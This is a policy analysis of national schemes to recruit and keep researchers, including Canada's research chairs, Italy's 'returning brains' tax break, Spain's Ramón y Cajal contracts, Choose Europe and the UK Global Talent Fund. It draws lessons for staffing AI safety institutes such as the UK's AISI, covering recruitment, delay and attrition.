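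Host universities published about ten more articles a year in the chairholder's area, a rise of 13.3%. The chairholders' own output grew modestly, about as much as that of researchers with ordinary chairs. So the universities gained mainly because productive researchers arrived, not because the money made them more productive.

The federal government spends about C$1.4 million a year, so ten articles a year cost it roughly C$143,000 each. Including matching funds would double that figure. SSHRC/NSERC warn that such comparisons mislead because the count leaves out papers by the rest of the team and the careers that the chairs helped to start. The objection is fair, but SSHRC/NSERC could not quantify those benefits.

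The same evaluation also reported problems. Nominations took so long that universities lost good candidates to other jobs. Some chairholders had to wait for their laboratories to be ready, and several thought seven years was too short to build such a large programme. Chairholders wrote mainly for other academics and produced little for government or public policy.

Italy began its "returning brains" scheme in 2004. Researchers of any nationality who have worked abroad for at least two years pay income tax on only a tenth of their research income. This tax break initially lasted three years and now lasts longer. In 2011, it saved a professor earning €120,000 about €45,700. Creanza's *'Returning Brains'* uses records on 90% of Italian faculty between 2000 and 2020 to assess what Italy gained from the scheme.

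The tax break clearly attracted people. Eligible researchers rose from 2% of new hires in 2001 to 12.5% in 2019, while the share of hires from abroad who didn't qualify rose by less than two percentage points. The eligible hires were also better on average than other academics, judging by citations to their work. But the scheme had no quality test, and about a third of these hires were below the average of the group they joined.

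To estimate how the hires affected their groups, Creanza compared groups whose new member was far above the group's average with groups whose new member was close to it. All of these groups had hired someone eligible, so they were more alike than groups with and without such a hire. After three years, average output in the groups with outstanding hires had risen by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely researchers in a field differ). A little under half of that increase was the newcomer's own work, and most of the rest came from better Italian researchers joining the group.

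Creanza estimates that recruits had zero spillover effect on the researchers already in place, with a margin of error that rules out a change of more than about 0.03 standard deviations in either direction. This is the clearest of the spillover results, and it agrees with Ash's 2024 reading that recruitment mostly moves good people into good departments. A single institute might be satisfied with that, but the country gains less than the institute does.

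The scheme cost Italy about €960 million in lost tax by 2019, including around €150 million for university researchers. Most of the rest went to researchers in companies, whose output Creanza could not measure. The scheme may also have harmed young Italians. The share of locally trained PhDs who worked in research in Italy fell by 15 percentage points between the cohorts of 2004 and 2014. Creanza sees this as consistent with newcomers taking their places, but universities also had hiring freezes at the time.

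Spain's Ramón y Cajal programme has offered five-year contracts in Spanish research centres since 2001, with a route to a permanent job. *An empirical assessment of the impact of public research contracts*, by Alonso-Borrego, Romero-Medina and Sánchez-Mangas, uses data on 4,967 applicants from 2002 and 2003 to compare winners with unsuccessful applicants who had similar CVs. The studies of China could not do this because they had no record of everyone who applied and failed. Both groups in the Spanish study wanted the same contract, which removes one important difference between recruits and outsiders.

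Winners of the contracts did much better than losers, but most of the gap disappeared when Alonso-Borrego and colleagues accounted for the winners being stronger to begin with. Over the next four years, the contracts had no effect on the number of papers, but winners in biology, chemistry and physics published in more influential journals. In engineering, the contracts made no clear difference. A later, published version of the study found that winners published more papers as well, so this result too changed between drafts. The gain in journal influence appears in both versions, so it is the more reliable finding.

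### What carries over to AI safety

Middle powers will probably find it easiest to attract capable researchers who have no team, budget or freedom to choose their own projects. In AI safety, many of the people who have all three work for frontier developers, and they resemble the Chinese scientists who turned down the offer. A higher salary might tempt some of them, but the Chinese evidence supports offering promising younger researchers a group to lead and the computing power it needs.

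Delay is a bigger problem. If recruits to a safety institute also took three years to become fully productive, a researcher on one of AISI's 24-month contracts would leave before then. The delay could be shorter, because much of it in China came from building laboratories and hiring students. A safety researcher who joins an existing team with software and computing power ready can start almost at once, but one who has to set up a new university group will probably face a delay closer to China's.

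Many recruits will also have to change subject, since few people have worked on AI safety for long. Huang and colleagues studied scientists who changed topics around the time of a move. Scientists whose research topics were all new had about 80% lower odds of being in the top half for citations than those with no new topics, and about 22% lower odds of being in the top half for number of papers. The scientists who changed topics may have differed in other ways, and fewer citations can mean only that they are not yet known in the new field. Even so, a government that recruits machine-learning researchers into safety should expect a slow start, and would do well to choose work close to what they already do. For example, an expert in testing software could move to evaluating AI agents more easily than to alignment theory.

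All the results in these studies are based on papers and citations, which are a poor measure of value in AI safety. A count of AISI's papers would leave out its Inspect software, its unpublished results and any faults that developers fixed quietly because of its tests. Paper counts could also overstate the value of a group that publishes steadily on old models without affecting anything a developer does. Researchers recruited to the Canadian chairs for academic excellence mostly went on writing for academics, so a government that wants tests its ministries can use has to ask for them in the job description.

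Peer spillovers may also be larger in AI safety than in an established science. In a country with five safety researchers, a newcomer who has run a pre-deployment evaluation could teach all of them something they could not have learned at home, while one more chemist in a department of 188 brings little that is new. Ash's finding that foreign-trained recruits helped colleagues most is consistent with this, though the effects he found were larger in large departments. No study has tested this in a field as young as AI safety.

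It will be hard to tell whether a talent programme for AI safety has worked, because it would involve so few people. The Canadian evaluators had only 26 chairholders to study and could not use standard statistical tests for some of their questions, and a safety institute might hire about 30 people. A government can still make a fair comparison possible if it records whom it nearly hired and who turned it down, much as Spain kept records of unsuccessful applicants. A few years later, someone could compare these people with those who were hired by checking who had found faults that developers fixed or written tests that other institutes use.

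## Do the recruitment drives since 2025 bring in AI safety researchers?

In 2025 the Trump administration cut billions of dollars from university research and restricted what academics could study, and other governments saw a chance to hire the people affected, according to BetaKit's article on Canada's programme, *Canada poaches 64 global scholars in bid to bolster domestic talent pipeline*. Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026) reports that foreign universities have since tempted American researchers with promises of stable funding and academic freedom. Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) argued that talent was Britain's most realistic AI strategy, partly because Washington's disputes with leading universities had led some researchers to look elsewhere.

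These drives have recruited hundreds of scientists, but there is little sign that any of these recruits specialise in AI safety. Canada's drive is the easiest to check because the government has published the name and subject of nearly every senior recruit. It is also large, and AI is among its priorities.

### Canada's four streams

The Government of Canada (2025) launched the Global Impact+ Research Talent Initiative on 9 December 2025. It plans to spend up to C$1.7 billion over 12 years on more than 1,000 researchers from abroad, including Canadians who want to come home. The money is split into four streams.

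| Stream | Budget | Size of each award | First results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Chairs | C$1 billion over 12 years | C$4m or C$8m over eight years | 64 chairs, August 2026 |
| Emerging Leaders | C$120m over 12 years | C$100,000 a year for six years | 63 posts to fill |
| Research Infrastructure Fund | C$400m over six years | Up to C$6m per chair | Follows the chairs |
| Research Training Awards | C$133.6m over three years | Doctoral: C$40,000 a year for three years. Postdoctoral: C$70,000 a year for two | 659 offers, May 2026 |

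Recruits must work in at least one of eight priority areas:

- advanced digital technologies, meaning AI, quantum technology and cybersecurity
- health, including biotechnology
- clean technology and natural resources
- the environment, including the Arctic and adaptation to climate change
- secure supplies of food and water
- the strength of communities and democracy
- new materials and manufacturing
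- defence, along with technologies that have both military and civilian uses

The awards are large by the standards of AI safety. A C$8 million chair with the maximum equipment grant would total C$14 million, 70 times the C$200,000 that CIFAR's safety projects received on average in 2025. A safety researcher who won one could hire a team and still afford a fair amount of computing power.

### The first 64 chairs

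The Government of Canada (2026) announced the first chairs on 27 August 2026. They will cost C$504 million over eight years. BetaKit counted 48 recruits from the United States, four from the UK, two from China and one each from ten other countries. The four Distinguished chairs, who receive the most funding, all came from American institutions, according to CKPG Today's *Canada recruits dozens of foreign scientists, researchers, poaching many from U.S* (2026).

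Most of the others also got the larger award. Of the 60 ordinary chairs the Government of Canada lists, 54 receive C$1 million a year and six receive C$500,000.

University Affairs' *Ottawa announces 64 new research chairs in international talent attraction strategy* lists the titles of all 64 chairs. Five mention AI, and none mentions AI safety, alignment or evaluation. Of the five, Aram Amassian's chair is in AI-driven discovery and manufacturing of semiconductors, James LeBeau's is in AI-enabled electron microscopy, Ajit Khosla's is in AI-driven systems for monitoring the environment, Tanya Berger-Wolf's is in "AI for Nature", and Patrick Charbonneau's is in the physics of complex materials and AI.

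Titles are an imperfect guide to what the recruits study, partly because universities write them with the government's priorities in mind. A computer scientist could study deceptive models under a title about digital trust. Two of the recruits are close enough to AI safety to be worth checking.

Ethan Zuckerman, who is moving from the University of Massachusetts Amherst to a chair in the digital public sphere at McGill University, is probably the recruit closest to being an AI safety researcher. McGill University (2026) describes him as a media scholar who studies how large technology platforms shape public debate, and says his work contributes to "transparent AI governance". That work could help a government write rules for AI companies, but Canada would still need someone else to find out whether a model would deceive its operators.

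Charbonneau is a physicist who uses theory and computer simulation to study glassy materials, according to Duke University's *Patrick Charbonneau*. In *Full Professor in Physics (Canada Impact+ Research Chair)*, an advert that closely matches his chair, Université de Montréal sought a leading theorist of statistical physics to apply the field to complex systems and AI development. Physicists have used the mathematics of disordered materials to study how neural networks learn, so this research might eventually help explain what goes on inside a model, but it would be a stretch to count it as alignment research today.

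The first round of chairs seems to have brought Canada no AI safety specialists. Each chairholder will build a team, so some could still hire one, and the government has more chairs to award.

### Why safety researchers are missing

This programme had a billion dollars for top researchers and named AI as a priority, but it didn't bring in even the few safety specialists a government might expect. It wasn't designed to build AI safety capacity, so it would be unfair to call it a failure on those grounds. There are several likely reasons why it didn't attract them.

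AI shares one of the eight priority areas, advanced digital technologies, with quantum technology and cybersecurity, and none of the areas is specific to AI safety. In the first round, 16% of the 192 chair applications (about 31) gave advanced digital technologies as their main area, compared with 37% for health, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada Impact+ Research Chairs and Canada Impact+ Emerging Leaders* (2026). If even one in ten of those 31 had been about AI safety, the committee would have had about three to consider and, at its overall funding rate of a third, would have funded about one.

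Researchers also can't apply by themselves. Under the Government of Canada's rules, a university has to recruit a candidate and then nominate them. Only universities that grant degrees can take part, so a non-profit like LawZero cannot nominate anyone. Universities tend to strengthen departments they already have, and few have a department with many AI safety researchers.

The timetable probably made this worse. Université de Montréal advertised its physics chair for about four weeks in January and February 2026 and planned to submit its application in March. With so little time, a university will do best by approaching people its professors already know. The rules also let universities reuse candidates from their search for Canada Excellence Research Chairs.

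Some universities did look for people closer to the subject. Brock University's *Canada Impact Research Chair in Artificial Intelligence and Social Change* advertised for someone to study how societies govern AI, including bias, accountability and surveillance. Computer scientists at the University of Manitoba also advertised, in *Canada Impact+ Research Chair in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Neither title is among the first 64. The universities may have found nobody suitable, lost in the competition, or decided to wait for the second round.

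The selection criteria favour a conventional academic career. Nominees must be full or associate professors, or be qualified to become one. The committee judges their academic merit, leadership and research programme, and considers whether the results could be put to use. These criteria might suit a professor of machine learning who has moved into safety, but they suit an engineer from a frontier company much less, since that person's best work may be software or a confidential test report. AISI would assess the same engineer with a coding test and an interview.

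AI safety researchers are even less likely to qualify for the Distinguished chairs, which add C$500,000 a year for people with honours on the level of a Nobel or Turing prize. The field is too young to have many such people.

The last reason is that American cuts fell on people who depend on public grants. Chloé Arson, a specialist in underground energy who is moving to McGill, told University Affairs that there was no large-scale funding in the US for projects like hers. Many AI safety researchers work for companies or for non-profits with private donors, so the cuts gave them less reason to move. A drive that relies on the unhappiness of American academics will mostly recruit from the fields where they are unhappy, even if its list of priorities is perfect.

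The second round may turn out better. It attracted 158 applications for chairs, of which 24%, or about 38, were mainly about advanced digital technologies, according to the Government of Canada's *Eddie Goldenberg Research Chairs of Canada and Canada Impact+ Emerging Leaders* (2026). Some of the 38 may be repeats, because universities could resubmit applications that failed in the first round. The programme has a maximum of 100 chairs, and 36 remain. Canada has few senior people in AI safety, so even one or two more chairs in the field would make a noticeable difference.

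### How fast is 19 months?

Canada named 64 researchers eight and a half months after launching the programme. That is quick for a national competition, and an improvement on the slow nominations for the Canada Excellence Research Chairs. But according to University Affairs, the chairholders will begin their research programmes in July 2027, 19 months after the launch.

The rules allow recruits up to 12 months to start work after accepting a chair, though some may arrive before July. Immigration isn't the main cause of the wait. The government aims to process recruits' work permits in two weeks, according to the Government of Canada's *Eddie Goldenberg Research Chairs of Canada Competition and Impact+ Emerging Leaders Competition*, but a professor may have to finish a teaching year, move a laboratory and find places for doctoral students.

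A country that wanted useful safety research within two years would have five months left. If the recruits then needed about three years to get a new group working well, as China's Young Thousand Talents did, they would be fully productive in 2030. By comparison, AISI had 23 technical researchers about eight months after it began. Academic chairs have other strengths, such as eight years of secure funding and students to train. A government could sensibly fund both chairs and an institute like AISI, but it shouldn't expect a chair to answer an urgent question about a model released next spring.

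### Younger recruits

The Emerging Leaders stream should suit AI safety better, because many people in the field are young. It pays universities C$100,000 a year towards a tenure-track post for someone within about five years of their first independent research job. The first round provides C$37 million for 63 of these posts, and universities are still filling them.

But a university can request one of these posts only when it nominates a chairholder, and the junior recruit has to work in the same priority area as the chair. A university that won a chair in wildfire resilience therefore cannot use the attached post to hire an alignment researcher, unless it can argue that alignment falls under the environment and climate. A shortage of AI chairs also limits the number of junior AI posts.

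The training awards have moved fastest. NSERC's *Minister Joly announces major milestone with Phase 1 results* reports that by 28 May 2026, less than six months after the launch, the government had offered 399 doctoral and 260 postdoctoral awards to people from 72 countries. A third of the nominees came from the US, compared with three-quarters of the chairholders. The announcement does not give the number of nominees who study AI or AI safety, or the number who accepted.

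These awards also cost much less than a chair. A doctoral award totals C$120,000 and a postdoctoral award C$140,000, so one C$8 million chair costs about as much as 57 postdocs. Postdocs are the more useful group for a government in a hurry, because they could contribute within months if they joined a group with working tools.

### Choose Europe

The EU launched Choose Europe for Science in May 2025 with €500 million. On 3 December 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen raised the total to €1.85 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU triples research funding to €1.85b as global scientists flock to EU* (2026). Most of the latest increase goes to the European Research Council (ERC), which awards grants to individual scientists in any subject.

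The drives do interest scientists. Applications from outside Europe for the ERC's advanced grants, which fund established researchers, rose from 44 to 164 in the 2026 round (Times Higher Education, *Sharp rise in ERC advanced grant applications from outside Europe*, 2026). Thirteen of these applicants won, up from four the year before, and nine of the 13 were in the US. Their success rate was about 8%, slightly below the overall rate of 9.6%, so the increase in winners came from more applications, not easier competition. Seven of the 13 requested the extra funding, up to €2 million each, that the ERC offers researchers who set up a new laboratory in Europe.

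That is a small number of people for so large a programme, and the competition has no quota for any field. Times Higher Education picks out the subjects of drug addiction, women's fertility and stuttering. An alignment researcher could apply, but would compete with more than 3,000 others from every science, probably with a shorter publication record than theirs.

A smaller part of Choose Europe pays for postdocs. The EU covers two or three years of each contract and the host institution must fund two more, according to Science|Business' *EU plans €51M Choose Europe call for research careers in 2027*. This directly addresses the problem of short contracts, because five years is long enough to finish a serious study and follow it up. The Commission selected 16 projects from 58 proposals, and ERA Portal Austria's *EC presents first 16 projects selected under MSCA's 'Choose Europe for Science'*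 (2026) lists AI among their fields. Each project must recruit at least three people, so at least 48 in total. It is too early to know whether any of these posts will go to safety researchers, because the first vacancies were only due to appear between September 2026 and early 2027, according to the European Commission's *MSCA funds 16 projects to strengthen long-term research careers in Europe*.

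National schemes have produced recruits sooner. In the second half of 2025, Germany's Global Minds Initiative selected 166 researchers and Austria awarded 25 fellowships to people leaving the US, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). Aix-Marseille University in France has hosted about 60 and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in Belgium has hired 12. These figures show that a European country can find willing researchers within months, but they don't show how many of them study AI.

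### Britain's Global Talent Fund

Britain's fund is much smaller, at £54 million over five years. It is meant to bring in 60 to 80 people, including both lead researchers and their team members, through 12 universities and research institutes (UKRO's *UK universities and research institutes delivering the Global Talent Fund announced*). That comes to between £675,000 and £900,000 per person, including research costs.

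The government chose the 12 with a formula that rewarded success in recruiting from abroad and winning ERC grants, and a high share of academic staff on Global Talent visas, according to Times Higher Education's *Global Talent Fund ‘formula’ questioned as heavy hitters miss out*. One senior researcher complained that leaving out London institutions that excel at hiring from overseas looked "just plain odd". The omission matters especially for AI safety, because much of Britain's expertise in the field is in London, around AISI and Google DeepMind.

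By June 2026 the fund had announced 18 recruits. The first eight included two computer scientists going to Cambridge, Katie Seaborn and Dong Ma, according to Times Higher Education's *UK to reimburse visa fees for AI and quantum researchers* (2026).

The UK government's *More leading researchers brought to the UK* describes none of the ten recruits announced in June as working on AI safety. By its descriptions, three of them work on something close to AI. Bryony DuPont will use AI to improve energy systems, Markus Tatzgern studies extended reality and how people interact with computers and AI, and Dimitris Angelakis works on quantum-enhanced AI.

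DSIT, which also housed AISI, provides the money. It therefore ran one scheme that deliberately recruited safety researchers and another that let universities choose the subject, and only the first shows clear results in AI safety.

### Money reserved for safety

A government that wants AI safety research can also set money aside for it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gave its first ten projects C$100,000 each, according to iNFOnews.ca's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. Bengio leads a project on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. Others cover ways to align AI systems with human values, foreign interference, and models that memorise private information from their training data.

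The ten grants together cost C$1 million, which is what one large chair receives in a year. At least two of them fund recognisable alignment research, so the institute got more alignment research for its C$1 million than the chairs programme seems to have got for C$504 million. The comparison is slightly unfair to the chairs programme, because the grants went to researchers who were already in Canada. A grant of C$100,000 can be enough for a professor to spend more time on safety, but few people would move their family to Montréal for it.

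Fellowships could fill the gap between a small grant and a professorship. Britain's research agency ARIA already runs one in a neighbouring subject, AI for science. The UK government counts at least 37 papers and 16 open-source releases from its first group of fellows. A safety fellowship could work in much the same way, with a panel of people from the field choosing the fellows and giving work samples as much weight as publications.

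At the C$70,000 a year that Canada's postdoctoral awards pay, 50 two-year fellowships reserved for alignment and evaluation would cost C$7 million, less than one large research chair. Giving each fellow a tenth of the AI use of OpenAI's median researcher would add about US$55,000 per person a year and roughly double the total, to slightly less than the cost of two such chairs. The stipend is far below what a frontier company pays, so the fellowships would appeal mainly to people who want to do this research for its own sake or can't yet get a job at a company.

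Experienced supervisors would be harder to find than money. Fifty newcomers need perhaps ten, and a country that lacks safety researchers doesn't have ten to spare. It could send some fellows to AISI or another established group for their first year, or start with a dozen fellows under one well-chosen senior recruit. A chair would be a good way to pay for that person, if a university nominated a candidate.

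## Do recruited researchers stay?

The recruitment drives since 2025 are too new to show whether people stay, since many recruits have yet to start work. AISI and Canada's older programme of AI chairs provide better evidence, but neither appears to publish how many researchers leave.

### How attrition limits an institute's size

An institute's attrition rate is the share of its staff who leave in a year. Suppose an institute hires *h* people a year and loses a share *a* of its staff. At first it grows, because it has few people to lose. As it gets bigger, the same share means more leavers, until they match the new hires and growth stops. At that point, if the institute has *S* staff:

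*a* × *S* = *h*, so *S* = *h*/*a*

The table below shows what this means for a hypothetical institute that hires 40 people a year.

| Who leaves | Staff after two years | Staff after five years | Final size | Share of staff in their first year, at final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of staff each year | 70 | 122 | 160 | 25% |
| 40% of staff each year | 64 | 92 | 100 | 40% |
| Everyone, after two years | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50% |

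After two years, the largest of the three institutes is the one whose first recruits are all about to leave. A government that compared them at that point could easily copy the wrong one. The institute with the shortest stays also ends up with half its staff in their first year, so the other half would have to spend much of their time teaching them.

Halving attrition increases an organisation's final size as much as doubling recruitment does. If each of AISI's roughly 100 technical staff stayed two years, it would need 50 hires a year to stay the same size, but with 25% annual attrition it would need 25. Those hires must also start work, and about one in seven of the people selected for China's Young Thousand Talents programme never did.

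### Canada's AI chairs

Canada has the longest-running national programme for AI researchers. The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme began in 2017 as part of the country's first AI strategy, and is separate from the Impact+ chairs announced in 2026. Each chair gives a professor five years of funding, and the programme aims to recruit researchers from abroad and keep those already in Canada.

The federal innovation department, ISED, has evaluated the programme twice. By March 2021 there were 105 chairs, 55 of them for recruits and 50 for people Canada wanted to keep, according to ISED (2022). The number rose from 113 in 2021–22 to 129 in 2023–24, according to ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), and reached 143 in May 2026. (The second evaluation has January 2025 on its cover but covers the period to 31 March 2025 and includes figures for that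 full fiscal year. ISED lists it under 2025–26, so the cover date is almost certainly wrong.)

A rising total can hide departures. In July 2025 CIFAR and the three national AI institutes told the government that there were 126 chairs, three fewer than in 2023–24, as reported in paNOW's *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers* (2026). The 42 chairs awarded in May 2026 comprised 22 new appointments and 20 renewals, going by the names in Davidson (2026), in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*. If everyone counted chairs in the same way, the number that ended between early 2024 and May 2026 was at least:

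129 + 22 − 143 = 8

That is about 3% a year, far below either rate in the illustration. The true rate is higher if CIFAR made other appointments in between. The rate also doesn't measure departures from Canada, because a professor can retire, or lose a chair and keep the university job.

Some did leave the country. The institutes told the government that chairs had gone to ETH Zurich, MIT and Elon Musk's company xAI, but press accounts of their letter don't give the number. The institutes were asking for money at the time, so they had a reason to stress the losses.

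Even a chair who stays may have less time for Canadian research. In May 2026, CIFAR renewed the chair of Jeff Clune, a professor at the University of British Columbia who had recently co-founded the start-up Recursive Superintelligence. Investors valued the company at US$4 billion in its first funding round (Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*). The programme counts him as one chair, the same as a professor with no other job.

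### What the survey and the ranking can show

ISED surveyed the chairs and found that 61% of those who replied had considered a similar post abroad. It treats this as evidence that the programme helps attract and keep researchers. In its 2022 evaluation, 39 of 52 people (75%) had considered such a post.

This suggests that the programme competes with foreign employers, but it doesn't prove that the programme kept anyone. Chairs who considered a job may not have had an offer, and ISED doesn't report how many would have gone abroad without a chair. Only 72 of the 120 chairs ISED approached replied, and the survey probably missed most of those who had already left. The 61% could also be a warning that most chairs are willing to look elsewhere.

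The other widely quoted figure suggests the opposite. Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers (the top 0.5%) fell from 10% in 2019, second only to the United States, to 3% in 2022, when it ranked sixth. ISED takes these figures and the definition of "most elite" from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank.

Canada's share of elite researchers could have fallen without anyone leaving. If Canada had gone from 10 of 100 elite researchers to 12 of 400, for example, its share would have dropped from 10% to 3% even though it gained two people. ISED gives a similar explanation, that Canada kept adding researchers but other countries added them faster. Researchers can also drop out of the top 0.5% while staying in Canada, and ISED doesn't explain how the ranking chose that group. Still, such a steep fall makes it hard to argue that the programme kept Canada level with its competitors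 at the very top.

Figures that track researchers' moves between countries would be more useful. The closest in either evaluation is an index of net migration among LinkedIn members with AI skills. Canada rose 20 places on this index between 2015 and 2019, to fourth. But the index isn't limited to top researchers, and CIFAR named its first 29 chairs only in 2018, so the programme can't explain much of the rise.

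Even less is public about the students. The chairs supervised 254 graduates in 2022–23 and 310 in 2023–24, well above the target of 160. Neither evaluation reports how many of them stayed in Canada, and Davidson says only that many continue in "academia and industry". ISED planned to survey trainees for the first evaluation but lacked contact details for most of them.

This gap is serious because the programme spends much of its money on training students. At one of the three institutes, 42% of spending on the chairs between January 2019 and March 2021 went to graduate students' pay and training. Even if every professor stayed in Canada, the programme could still be training people mainly for foreign companies.

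### The doubt about renewal

The chairs programme nearly ran out of money for new appointments. In July 2025 CIFAR and the institutes asked the government for C$186 million to extend it to 2036. They warned that Canada would have no means of recruiting more AI talent from the end of March 2026, according to *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy* (Hemmadi, 2026). The government left the request out of its November budget, and in January 2026 a spokesman for the AI minister said it had not announced a decision.

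On 21 May CIFAR committed the last C$24 million to the 42 new and renewed chairs, about C$114,000 a year each. Two weeks later the government published a new national strategy to continue the programme and expand it to nearly 200 chairs, according to CIFAR's *Statement on Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026).

Elissa Strome, who runs the AI strategy at CIFAR, had told Hemmadi that there would be "no gap", because every existing chair had funding until at least March 2027. She was right about the funding, but the institutes had told the government that academics start looking for jobs nine to 12 months in advance. A professor whose funding ended in March 2027 would have started looking between about April and June 2026, and the new strategy did not come out until 4 June.

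There is no evidence that the delay drove anyone away, but it created a risk that a government could avoid by deciding on renewals at least 18 months before funding ends.

### Who has left AISI?

AISI does not appear to publish a turnover figure, and its headcounts don't show how many people leave. An institute that grows by three people a month might be hiring three and losing none, or hiring eight and losing five. AISI had about 200 staff in all roles in June 2026, according to *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's advert for its next director.

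Most publicly known departures involve senior people. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of AISI's founding members, left in August 2024 after two years in government, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Adam Beaumont, the former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as the head of AISI (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Beaumont then returned to GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete took over in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). AISI has had three directors since November 2024. That is a lot of change at the top, but it is weak evidence of how long an ordinary engineer stays.

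The most important scientific loss was Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, who had joined in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI* he explains that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would continue to advise AISI. He calls the job his favourite so far and urges experienced researchers to apply to replace him, so there is little reason to suspect that he was unhappy.

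Irving left AISI to start an alignment non-profit, first called Sequent and now Resolution. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported its launch in June 2026. The founders' announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, names Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's Alignment Team as co-founders and adds that more researchers from the team have joined. It doesn't give a number, and it is unclear how many people remain on the team.

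Irving's family reasons presumably don't explain why the others went with him. Their departure may also matter more than if the same number of people had left from across an organisation of 200. The Alignment Team ran AISI's Alignment Project, and few governments have anyone who could take over that work.

In the same month, the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a chief research officer to lead the institute alongside the director. The advert, *Chief Research Officer*, offers a salary of £230,000 to £240,000, at least £85,000 more than the top of AISI's usual technical range. The director's job, which the adverts describe as its equal, pays at most £162,500. AISI evidently expects a leading scientist to be harder to attract than a senior manager.

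### Why AI researchers move

Nobody seems to have measured how strongly pay, family and other motives each influence an AI safety researcher's decision to change jobs. The Canadian and British cases allow only a rough comparison.

Universities also compete for researchers, though company pay gets most of the attention. The Canadian institutes blamed "financially generous offers" for the pressure on their chairs, and cited reports of technology companies offering huge packages to star researchers. But two of the three destinations they named, ETH Zurich and MIT, are universities. Strome also told Hemmadi that some top researchers still choose Canadian academic posts over Silicon Valley money.

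The AISI leavers whose next employer is named above all went to a non-profit or another part of government, and none went to a frontier developer. This is only weak evidence against pay drawing researchers away, because an engineer who quietly joins Anthropic is much less likely to make the news than a chief scientist who starts an organisation. AISI's advert is better evidence that pay matters, since a government doesn't normally offer £230,000 unless it thinks it has to.

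Contract length matters most for people who would like to stay. AISI's 24-month terms force them to make a decision even if they are happy there. Canada's chairs last five years. Chairholders and officials interviewed by ISED valued this stability, partly because it let researchers switch quickly to new subjects, including AI safety.

Researchers can still leave a longer contract, though. Daniel Murfet, another of Resolution's founders, had earlier given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. In its adverts, AISI asks the new director to stay at least three years and the better-paid chief research officer at least one, but neither commitment is binding. The shorter request suggests that AISI doesn't expect to keep a top scientist for long.

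**Family** is the only reason Irving gives for moving. Governments can't do much about that, and it may be a bigger problem for institutes that recruit abroad, because more of their staff have relatives in another country. An overseas office might help. AISI announced one in San Francisco in 2024, but Irving doesn't mention working from there. Family can also keep people in place, and both Strome and people interviewed for ISED's first evaluation listed quality of life among Canada's attractions.

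There is less direct evidence that **computing power** affects whether researchers stay. People interviewed for ISED's second evaluation said that good access to it helps attract researchers and complained that Canada had too few processors, but ISED names nobody who left for that reason.

Resolution's plans give some idea of what alignment researchers now want. The founders hope to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. They are seeking that much money largely because they expect to use AI heavily to automate research. The initial sum equals one to two years of funding for AISI, a much larger organisation. A public institute that pays good salaries but rations AI use could lose people to a group like this, even if the group pays no more. AISI does have better access to unreleased models, which Resolution's founders worry developers may refuse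 to share with independent groups that lack strong security.

Colleagues are among the best-supported reasons for staying. In ISED's second survey, 79% of the Canadian chairs named contact with the AI institutes as a benefit of the programme, and 77% named contact with other chairs. Only the freedom to recruit researchers and students was named more often, by 85%. Interviewees for the first evaluation said that pioneers such as Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton had attracted others, and that some Canadians had returned from abroad because of the opportunities at the institutes.

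Sutton's career shows that a strong university group can outlast a company's local office. He, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, all professors at the University of Alberta, led Google DeepMind's Edmonton office until it closed. All three are still at the university, and CIFAR renewed their chairs in May 2026.

But people who stay for their colleagues may also leave with them. Resolution's founders say that working together at AISI and Timaeus, the alignment non-profit where Murfet was head of research, was one of their main reasons for joining forces. An institute built around one admired scientist therefore risks losing other researchers if that scientist leaves.

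**Mission** probably explains why many of these people took government jobs. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving said he joined partly because coordination on AI was important and under-resourced. Two years later, in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he told Reed (2026) that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave and join governments. He argued that companies already have many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than in a government. AISI had also given him things that companies could not, such as closeness to national security officials and a chance to be heard by other governments.

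By then Irving had left government himself, for a non-profit rather than a company. Resolution's founders say they are staying outside the developers so that they are free to raise the alarm if alignment turns out to be very hard, and to avoid the narrow range of approaches that Irving saw inside companies. Their sense of mission seems to have shaped the kind of employer they chose, but it gave them no particular reason to stay in Britain, since someone who wants AI to be safe for the whole world can work on it from Berkeley as well as from London.

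The evidence is thin, but it suggests that pay and mission matter most in whether a researcher works for a company, while family and colleagues matter more in which country they work in. Governments can do little about families, but they control contract lengths and computing budgets, and improving either costs less than closing the pay gap with a frontier developer.

### Are people who leave still useful?

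An attrition rate overstates the loss of expertise because it counts people who move elsewhere in government. Ilott and Beaumont both left AISI but stayed in the British government. Ilott became director general for emerging technology and AI in AISI's parent department, where in June 2026 he was briefing candidates for AISI's two top jobs, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ. AISI also regained expertise when de Zoete, who had helped to set it up while he was a government adviser, came back to run it.

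People who leave government altogether can still contribute, though usually less. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk at AISI who is now at the Constellation Institute, explained in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* how Britain helps its officials understand frontier AI. Such explanations spread what AISI has learned, but they don't give Britain another evaluator.

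Irving's advice is more useful because he knows AISI's research and most of the people doing it. He can tell AISI whether an experiment is worth running, but he can't supervise it every day because he is in California and has his own organisation.

Resolution could help or harm Britain. It plans to publish openly by default, so AISI can use its results, and it lets some researchers work from London. But most of its staff will be in Berkeley, and it is looking for experienced researchers, whom AISI also needs. Its founders admit that they may worsen the shortage of these researchers, and they don't currently plan to hire people who need much mentoring. Resolution could therefore take senior staff from AISI without training anyone to replace them.

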